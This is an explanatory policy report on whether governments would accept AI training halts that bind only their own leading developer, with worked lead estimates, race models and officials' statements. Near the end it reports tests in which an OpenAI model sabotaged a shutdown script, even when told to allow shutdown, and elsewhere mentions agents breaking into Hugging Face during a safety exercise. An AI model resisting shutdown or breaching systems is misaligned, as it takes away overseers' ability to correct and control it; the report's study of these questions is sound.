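# Whether governments would accept AI training halts that bind only their own leading developers

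## What a halt on one developer asks of its government

An AI training halt is an order to stop building a more capable model. Some proposals for international AI rules would let an outside body give such an order to one company at a time. For example, an American company's newest model might, in testing, break into well-defended computer systems without human help. An international body would review the results, find that the model had passed an agreed danger level, and order the company to stop training, while its competitors in the United States and China continued. The US government would then have to enforce the order or refuse, and the company might be its national champion, the developer it regards as securing the country's position in AI. The Chinese government would face the same choice if a Chinese company reached that level first. Nobody knows whether either government, or any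 other, would accept a halt that applied only to its own leading company.

### What stops and what continues

Frontier training produces the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies that do it are called frontier developers. In training, a computer runs a model on very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The first and longest stage uses text and other recorded material. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces behavior that earned a high score. Dangerous abilities can emerge at any stage, so a halt that covered only the first stage would leave much of the risk in place.

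A capability trigger is a measured level of dangerous ability that sets off a halt once a model reaches it. A compute threshold instead caps the amount of calculation used in training, regardless of what the model can do. Developers have already written capability triggers for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. At Critical, the company commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that match the danger. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general instruction.

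In 2026 OpenAI reached its own trigger. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In the meantime the company had paused only part of its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).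 OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The company complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it had chosen the measures itself and could lift them. No government had ordered them, and they did not bind any competitor.

An international rule could not simply borrow triggers of this kind. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out that they share no benchmark. Companies can also change their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the document that defines its Critical level as its models approached that level.

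Deciding whether a fixed trigger has been met still takes judgement. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating system. Twenty-five days passed between the first public warning and the finding. A government whose leading company stood to lose from such a finding would have a motive to dispute it, and could do so by questioning the judgements behind it.

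A halt on training also differs from a ban on releasing or using a model. The company in the opening case could go on selling the models it already had. Government action in the United States has focused on models already in use. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, another American frontier developer, and the company had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance, according to Tom's Hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, uses "halt" more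 broadly, to mean a coordinated stop to both development and deployment. Here a halt means a stop to frontier training unless the text says otherwise.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if set below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. A government that orders one company to halt training would have to decide whether the company's researchers may keep working on data and algorithms.

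### The four scopes

Proposals differ most in whom they stop.

| Scope | Who stops frontier training | Who continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-only halt | The developer whose model crossed the trigger | Its competitors at home and abroad |
| National halt | Every frontier developer in one country | Developers in all other countries |
| Common trigger rule | Any party's developer, once its own model crosses the shared trigger | Developers still below the trigger, and those in states outside the agreement |
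| Worldwide halt | Every frontier developer in every participating country, at the same time | Only developers in states outside the agreement |

Under a developer-only halt, the company loses time, and probably customers and staff, to all its competitors, while its country loses only what its remaining companies cannot make up. The usual measure is the lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's.

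Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, that all developers advance at the same speed, and that a halt lasts six months. If only the leader stops, the competitor catches up after two months and then pulls ahead. The halted company loses first place and six months of work. The American lead over China falls from seven months to five, and would stay at five if the halt lasted a year. A six-month national halt would cut the lead to one month, while a worldwide halt would leave it at seven.

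A second domestic company softens the loss only if it is close behind the halted one. In a country with a single frontier developer, halting that developer halts all of the country's frontier training, so the government has good reason to treat the company's loss as its own. Even in the United States, the loss could be smaller or larger than this arithmetic suggests. Engineers who left the halted company for a domestic competitor would speed that competitor up, and the halted company's idle chips might do the same if the competitor rented them. But engineers who went abroad would help the foreign rival.

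### A named company and a shared trigger

The halt in the opening case could come from either of two rules. The first names the American company, or covers American developers and exempts the rest. The second is a common trigger rule, which is identical for every party and caught the American company first because that company was ahead. On the day of the order, both rules have the same effect, since one company stops and the others continue. When the next developer reaches the same level of danger, a common trigger rule stops it too, while a rule that names one company lets it keep training.

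With the same invented numbers, and the trigger set at the leader's present level, the second American company would have to stop after two months. Both companies would then be halted while the Chinese developers caught up. If the halts were still in force after seven months, the American lead would be gone, and the leading Chinese developer would have to stop too. A common trigger rule can therefore reduce the leading country's lead by more than a halt on one named company would, but it also limits the rival, which the named halt does not. The value of that limit to Washington depends on whether it believes Beijing would obey in the seventh month, because the American companies would have to stop first, with only a promise that the Chinese developer would follow. If China were ahead, Beijing would have to make the same judgment about Washington.

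A rule with the same wording for everyone can thus burden some far more than others. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, against 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union, so a neutral rule on frontier training would for now mainly affect American firms. The same happens domestically with the Kill Switch Act, which names no company but covers only those that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. Finke expects the incentives of states entering an agreement to depend sensitively on how far the leader is ahead of the next country.

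Governments would also want to know who decides when training may resume. OpenAI decides this for itself, but an international rule would give the decision to someone else. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He expects states to insist on a plausible way out of an AI agreement, because their view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. He argues that if an expert council decided the matter, states could see its judgement as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. A halt on one developer would strengthen that objection, because only that developer's government would be waiting for permission.

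### Who has to agree

The demands of a halt fall first on the head of government. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have dealt with AI in person, most recently in November 2026. They agreed then that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement does not cover training.

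Security agencies may want the company's work under tighter control without wanting it to end. A model that crosses a cyber trigger can, by definition, do things that an intelligence service would like to do, and the same agencies would be the first to worry about a foreign model with the same abilities. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would issue its orders in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which gives some idea of which American offices would expect a say.

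Legislatures may have to approve a treaty, pass the law that enforces it, or both. In the United States, President Trump can no longer rely on his own party alone for those votes, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised abroad. In China the Communist Party leadership directs both the legislature and the security agencies, so fewer people could block an agreement there.

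The companies have no formal vote, but they control the models and the test results, and they employ the people who can interpret them. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay voluntarily. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that even an incident hotline between the two countries would first require domestic systems that oblige companies to report serious incidents. A halt would require at least the same systems. The halted company's domestic competitors would have reason to support the halt, because they would gain its customers, and reason to oppose it, because they might be next to reach the trigger.

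### The evidence available

No one has put a treaty with a developer-only halt or a common trigger before any government. The closest thing to an official proposal came in September 2026, when 22 political leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could convene governments once AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to continue talks, to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, and to keep military decisions, including those about nuclear weapons, under human control, but none of these agreements would stop a training run.

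Researchers outside government have proposed going further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let a technical body pause a single training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which states would pause AI once their AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

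The evidence on how governments would respond is therefore indirect. Strategic models can estimate how a halt would affect a country's lead, but their assumptions about speed and danger may be wrong. Official statements record what governments say they would accept, and some of those statements are bargaining positions. Restrictions that governments have already placed on their own developers are better evidence, although a country gives up less by limiting sales of a model than by limiting development of its successor. States have sometimes accepted treaty limits on their arms while certain rivals remained unbound, but those treaties covered weapons that governments owned, not the main product of a private company. Ratification votes show what conditions legislatures attach to such treaties. Surveys and experiments measure how much one-sided restraint the public says it would tolerate, usually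 in hypothetical cases. Draft agreements show what their designers thought states might sign, but no state has yet negotiated over them.

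## Models of how a halt changes a country's lead

A government that considers halting its leading developer has two possible losses to compare: the damage a dangerous model could do, and the ground that rivals would gain while the developer stood still. In its simplest form, the government gains from accepting the halt if

r × D > q × V + C

Here r is the amount by which the halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and D is the damage the catastrophe would do to the country. On the other side, q is the amount by which the halt raises the chance that a rival overtakes the country, V is the harm from losing the lead, and C is the economic cost of the delay.

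Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government scores the harm from the catastrophe at 100, from losing the lead at 20 and from the halt's economic cost at 0.5. A halt that raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 percentage points then has an expected harm of 2.5, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 points. If the halt raised the chance of losing the lead by 30 points, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 6.5 points. The threshold would also be 6.5 points if the halt raised the chance of losing the lead by 10 points but the government scored that loss at 60.

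Nobody can measure these quantities, and governments that agree on the facts about a model may still disagree about the halt. Finke cites nuclear inspections as a case where states gave up considerable control because they believed strongly in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke assumes that states negotiating over AI would take its risks about as seriously. If they took them less seriously, r × D would be smaller and they would be willing to give up less.

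How much harm losing the lead would do is also disputed. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and might let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger more than shown it. He argues that a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers, and that an advantage matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. On that view, a lead of a few months may be worth little, though a government could not be sure in advance which months would matter.

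The size of the lead affects both sides of the condition. A country with a long lead can stop for months before a rival passes it, so q is small. The rival also needs those months to build an equally dangerous model, so the halt delays the danger for longer and r is larger. The case for stopping alone is weaker when the lead is short, because the rival soon builds an equally dangerous model and overtakes the country.

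### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months (Curtis, 2026, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*).

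Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary partly because they use different methods. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the latest Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. Comparing the Chinese model with the American record just above it makes the gap look too short, and comparing it with the record just below it makes the gap look too long. The third method is to draw a smooth line through the American records.

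Estimates of how far Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails American models depend heavily on how the gap is measured. Kimi K3 had the best Chinese score, 157.3, in the data that Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026. It came out in July, 4.4 months after the first American model with a higher score and 5.3 months after the last record-setting American model with a lower one. Epoch's trend line gives a gap of 5.1 months. Kimi K3 looks much further behind when measured in points against Astra, the OpenAI model that crossed the company's Critical cyber level. Epoch gave Astra a score of 167 in September, 9.7 points higher than Kimi K3, which amounts to more than eight months at the recent rate of progress.

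Converting a gap in points into months is unreliable. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's recent pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

A government could therefore find a credible estimate to support almost any position. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down without China, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that China is too far behind for slower American progress to make the United States lose its position. Both have a strong case if the lead is 14 months, but if it is four months, a single delayed model could use up most of it.

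### A worked example

The index can be used to estimate roughly how each kind of halt would affect a country's lead. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little under 1.2 a month. The estimates assume that OpenAI is at 167, Astra's score, and that 167 is also the trigger. They also assume that Anthropic is at 165, close to Epoch's trend line for early September, and that the leading Chinese developer is seven months behind OpenAI, at about 159. All developers advance at the same speed until a halt stops them.

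If only OpenAI stops, Anthropic, which is 2 points behind, passes OpenAI's score of 167 after about 1.7 months. The American lead over China falls from 7 months to 5.3 and then stays there. If all American developers stop and China does not, the lead is gone in seven months. Under a common trigger rule, OpenAI stops at once, Anthropic stops 1.7 months later, and the Chinese developer stops in month 7, when all three have the same score.

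The table repeats the exercise for a gap of four months, which puts the Chinese developer at about 162.

| Who halts at 167 | When someone trains past 167 | American lead, from 7 months | American lead, from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | After 1.7 months (Anthropic) | Falls to 5.3 months | Falls to 2.3 months |
| All American developers | After 7 or 4 months (a Chinese developer) | Gone in month 7 | Gone in month 4 |
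| Any developer that reaches 167 | Nobody, while the halts hold | Parity from month 7 | Parity from month 4 |
| All developers at the same time | Nobody, while the halt holds | Stays at 7 months | Stays at 4 months |

In both one-sided cases, the United States loses one month of lead for each month in which nobody trains past the trigger. The loss and the delay are both 1.7 months when OpenAI stops alone, and both seven months when all American developers stop. A longer halt on OpenAI would hurt the company more but add no further delay, because Anthropic would already have passed the trigger.

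Because Anthropic is close behind OpenAI, its continued work protects the national lead but also recreates the danger that stopped OpenAI. If Anthropic were six months behind instead, halting OpenAI would delay the danger by six months and reduce the country's lead from seven months to one. On these assumptions, a developer-only halt delays the danger only by as much as it shortens the national lead. The exception would be a danger specific to OpenAI, such as a flaw in how it trains its models, that Anthropic's next model would not share.

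A common trigger rule is a better trade-off if everyone obeys it. The United States still loses its whole lead, but only once, and nobody trains past a score of 167 while the halts last. Even with equal scores, the countries would still differ in other respects. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial advantage in it. If all halts ended together, American developers might pull ahead again.

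If Washington came to doubt that Beijing would stop its developer in month 7, a right to withdraw would help only if it took effect in time. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because he fears that a country outside the agreement might build a large data center, which has taken as little as four months. Washington would therefore have to give notice by month 3 to be free in month 7, long before the Chinese developer reached the trigger. If the Chinese developer were four months behind, Washington would have to give notice on the day OpenAI stopped. A shorter notice period would solve this problem but also make it easier for Beijing to leave just before its own developer had to halt.

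### What the example leaves out

The index covers only models that Epoch can test, and companies may have better ones that they have not released. For instance, Epoch's table has no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to only a small number of organizations. The true gap would be smaller than the index shows if a Chinese company had a better unreleased model, or larger if an American one did. A halt that stopped releases as well as training would make the gap harder to measure.

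The scores are also less precise than the calculations imply. In the September data, which do not include Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7, a difference worth about three weeks of progress. Each score had a margin of error of about three points either way. In early September, Epoch's 90% prediction range for the next American record was 162 to 171, which is wider than the entire gap with China. Under a rule that stopped whichever company was in front, the company stopped would in some months be a matter of chance. A real trigger would also depend on tests for particular dangerous abilities, and a model can be far ahead in cyberattack without having the highest general score.

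Countries may advance at different rates. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. Measured only from January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 held the Chinese record, it rose by nearly 20 points a year. At 12 points a year, a Chinese developer would close the seven-month gap in just over eight months, and at 20 it would take five. Both figures depend heavily on which models are used as the start and end points. The pace at the frontier has also changed before. Epoch AI found growth of 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in 2024. At that rate, Anthropic would need four months to catch OpenAI, and the Chinese developer would need more than 16.

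Copying could change the result in either direction. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of someone else's. A Chinese company that stole OpenAI's model would close the gap immediately. But if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, it should slow once American developers stop producing better ones, since there would be no model above 167 to copy. Catching up with a halted leader would then be much easier than overtaking it, and a national halt would set the United States back less than the table suggests. The result therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which outsiders have no good way to find out.

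### What the formal models add

The example assumes each developer moves at a fixed speed. In a real race, developers and governments respond to one another, and several formal models study how. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain skill and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most left over wins. Disaster is certain if the winner gave up nothing for safety and impossible if it gave up the full amount, which the model sets at 1. The model also assigns teams a level of enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

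When all teams know each other's skill, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. With an enmity of 1, the second team would take any risk to win, so the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. It would then have a 30% chance of a safe AI of its own, which it values no more than a 60% chance of a safe AI that belongs to its rival, because the rival's AI is worth half as much to it.

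In this model, a halt that shortens the lead leaves less room for safety after the halt ends. This counts against stopping one developer briefly and then letting the race resume. Less obviously, the danger in the model can also grow when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. An international body would provide such information if it announced which company had crossed a trigger. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements. Under a common trigger rule, test results that might frighten a rival into rushing would also show it that the leader had to stop.

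The time gained from a halt may not be enough to bring its intended benefit. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race between states for a risky technology, in which states can cut corners to win. They warn that technical advances in safety do not necessarily make the race safer, because states may respond by competing harder. If a government used the results of a halt to let its developer go faster afterwards, r could be much smaller than the halt's length suggests.

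An older debate in international relations is about how much losing the lead harms a country. Suppose a common trigger rule gave the United States and China a safety benefit worth 5 each, but also shifted an advantage worth 3 from the United States to China. The United States would gain 2 and China 8. A US government that cared only about its own result would sign, while one that cared about its position relative to China would see that it had lost 6 relative to China.

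Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), asks when a state would care about the 6. In his model, states want only to do well for themselves, but one of them may later use its advantage to attack. Cooperation breaks down when the losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option, because a rival's larger gain is then a threat. If the losses would be too large for war to be worth starting, the states can cooperate even if one gains more. For AI, V then depends on whether a few months' lead could be turned into military force, which Bauschard and Amodei disagree about. Nuclear weapons, which would make war between the two countries extremely destructive, are a reason to put V lower than Amodei does, unless AI could one day make those weapons ineffective.

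Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that worries about relative gains impede cooperation most when only two states matter. With more states, one that gains less than its partner still gains relative to those outside the deal. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case. A third country with strong developers would make the United States and China less concerned with each other's gains, but it would also be one more country that had to halt training.

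Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the security case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would raise the risk of war between the great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of a concentration of power that would undermine democracy at home. A rival that expected the winner to dominate it would have strong reason to attack or sabotage the project first. Bauschard cites a similar warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

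A large lead would then be dangerous in itself, and a government would lose less by giving some of it up than V in the acceptance condition implies. Katzke and Futerman also think the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather stop if the other stopped and races only because it fears that the other will not. They think the governments are wrong to see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a good argument for a worldwide halt or a reciprocal one, which a state begins or continues only if a named rival does the same. It gives much less support to a halt on one company, which offers the United States no assurance about China. The argument also depends on both governments believing that they could lose control of the technology, because a government that expected to keep control would still have reason to race.

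### The lead in developers' own policies

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it wrote and can revise, the company once promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If rivals were as close as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the worked example, a company with this policy would rarely have to stop, however dangerous its newest model was.

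In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and each could check that the others had stopped. That would take well-resourced developers in several countries and an agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. One laboratory could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less", since it would mainly change which company was in front. The worked example, with a delay of 1.7 months, is consistent with this. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. It also notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before publishing the proposal, and that a general pause might protect the company's position against newer companies.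 A government would want someone other than Anthropic to check the claim that stopping one company achieves little, although Anthropic's interest does not make the claim wrong.

In September, Amodei moved the argument from companies to countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for pacing, which he distinguishes from halting. Companies would take longer to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei wants any slowdown to be coordinated, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments around the world. *AI slow down* (Bauschard and Kumari, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because anything more would let China pull ahead.

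If China continued at full speed, the United States could delay its own developers only by the length of its lead before China caught up. At half speed, for example, American developers would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months, and by then they would be seven months behind their original schedule. The slower they went, the sooner the lead would run out, but the total delay would always be seven months. Amodei hopes for a longer delay, writing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead matched Epoch's average gap, the United States could get about half of the one-year delay by itself.

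Amodei sees two ways to find the rest. The first is to widen the lead. According to Kumari, he believes that tighter limits on chip sales to China and better protection against smuggling and theft could do this over the next three to five years. That is longer than the six to 12 months within which he warns that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. The second is an agreement with China, which he thinks would need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He considers a broad limit on the speed of AI development much harder to achieve, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. The two approaches also conflict, because measures meant to keep China behind give Beijing less reason to join an agreement.

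By November Amodei was asking for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from entirely taking over the building of their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet his September limit would not rule out a halt on one American company. In the worked example, stopping OpenAI shortens the United States' seven-month lead by 1.7 months, while stopping Anthropic does not shorten it, because OpenAI is already ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's policy would still not require it to pause voluntarily in that position, since it has no lead over OpenAI.

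## American officials and security analysts on halting first

Amodei's limit would allow a halt on one American company, but he could not impose it on his competitors. The officials who would have to enforce such a halt have spoken mostly about the whole country stopping while China continues.

### What Bessent and Trump have said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI in the administration's dealings with China, has most plainly rejected halting first. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. He told a Breitbart News event the same day that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, and indicated that even the large US defense budget would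 not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that Bessent had already ranked the danger of China getting ahead in AI above safety and job losses in a June speech to the Economic Club of New York.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, a reporter in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named no rules, and he thought that winning would itself help with the risks, as ABC7 San Francisco's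 *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports. In a phone call to a technology conference that month, he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*).

Trump was milder on 8 November, five days after his party lost both chambers of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told Ross Douthat in an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*. He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. When Douthat said that some AI executives see a 10% chance of their technology destroying humanity, Trump replied that the danger was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien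 des garde-fous pour l'IA*. On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but promised to handle its "bad elements" carefully (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026)).

In the acceptance condition, Bessent puts a very high value on V, the harm from losing the lead. Trump thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, so he doubts that r, the reduction in that risk from a halt, could be very large. A government that held both views would have little reason to give up any of its lead.

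Still, Trump objected in November to falling far behind, and a halt on one company need not cause that. In the worked example, stopping OpenAI alone leaves American developers more than five months ahead of China's. His Shenzhen statement is a greater obstacle because it rejects international rules whether or not they harm the country. An international body's order to a single American company would presumably count as globalist regulation even if the country lost nothing by obeying it.

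### Companies that stop themselves

Bessent does not mind if an American company slows down voluntarily. When Axios asked him in early October about AI executives who wanted government rules, he said "They should slow down" and compared them to the fictional serial killer Hannibal Lecter asking someone to stop him (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter* adds that he called the companies very cooperative. His example was OpenAI's decision to delay a new model after internal tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions.

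The administration was thus content for one leading company to hold a model back while its American and Chinese competitors carried on. This is the closest any of these statements comes to approving a developer-only halt, but it still falls short. OpenAI delayed a release, which is a smaller step than stopping work on the next model, and the company could change its mind at any time. According to elbalad.news' *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*, Bessent also told Axios that the overall aim was to speed AI up safely, with the companies responsible for their own systems. Trump had rejected new federal rules that same week, preferring self-regulation with outside auditors under a non-binding agreement.

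The companies do not think they can do what Bessent suggests. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, responded that nobody can ensure safety from second place. Bessent makes the same argument about the country when he rejects a pause because China would continue. If that argument holds for the United States, it also holds for Anthropic, whose competitors are closer behind it than China is behind the United States. A government order stopping all the companies together could solve part of their problem, but Bessent rejects such a national halt.

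He also distrusts the companies' motives. In September he told the House Financial Services Committee that large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competition, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This suspicion applies better to a general pause than to a halt that binds only the leading company, because that company would be unlikely to seek such a halt to protect itself.

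Some members of Congress want to go much further. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the dangers of superintelligence. According to VOA, she wrote that Congress should urgently "pause advanced AI development" and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Congress can bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so a pause on her timetable would almost certainly begin before any Chinese one. The United States would also lose more of its lead than it would if only one company halted. Her post alone does not show that her party would vote for such a law.

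### Military and cyber power

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest security case against limits. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Most of their recent examples come from the section on the current state of AI, and they disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of that section.

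Their main objection is that a slower United States would lose its military advantage. They think going as fast as possible is the only plausible way to keep American weapons superior and to control how far a conflict escalates. Bessent makes the same point in his remark about the defense budget. The evidence for this objection is mostly political. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants a different world order, is preparing to invade Taiwan, and will use AI for these purposes whatever agreements it signs. Even if all of this is true, it does not show how much military strength the United States would lose by delaying a few months, and Dodge and Hochberg give no estimate.

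The objection is strongest against a long national halt. If only one company stops, the armed forces can keep using its existing models and buy newer ones from its competitors. They would lose more if they depended on the halted company for something no competitor could supply.

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence suggests that developing AI quickly carries military risks. They cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the scenarios were contrived, but they conclude that AI is developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of its own" and that controlling its spread is therefore very important. Keeping such a model from China would not make it obey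 an American commander. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and he expects repeated fatal mistakes. He supports limiting which military decisions machines may make, which would not restrict training.

A more direct objection to stopping one company is the loss of cyber capability. A cyber trigger would stop the company whose model is best at breaking into systems, and that model may also be the best at finding flaws before an enemy does. Dodge and Hochberg point to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, one 27 years old. They infer that a single company can now produce more offensive cyber capability than a state, and argue that the best defense against an advanced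 AI is a better one.

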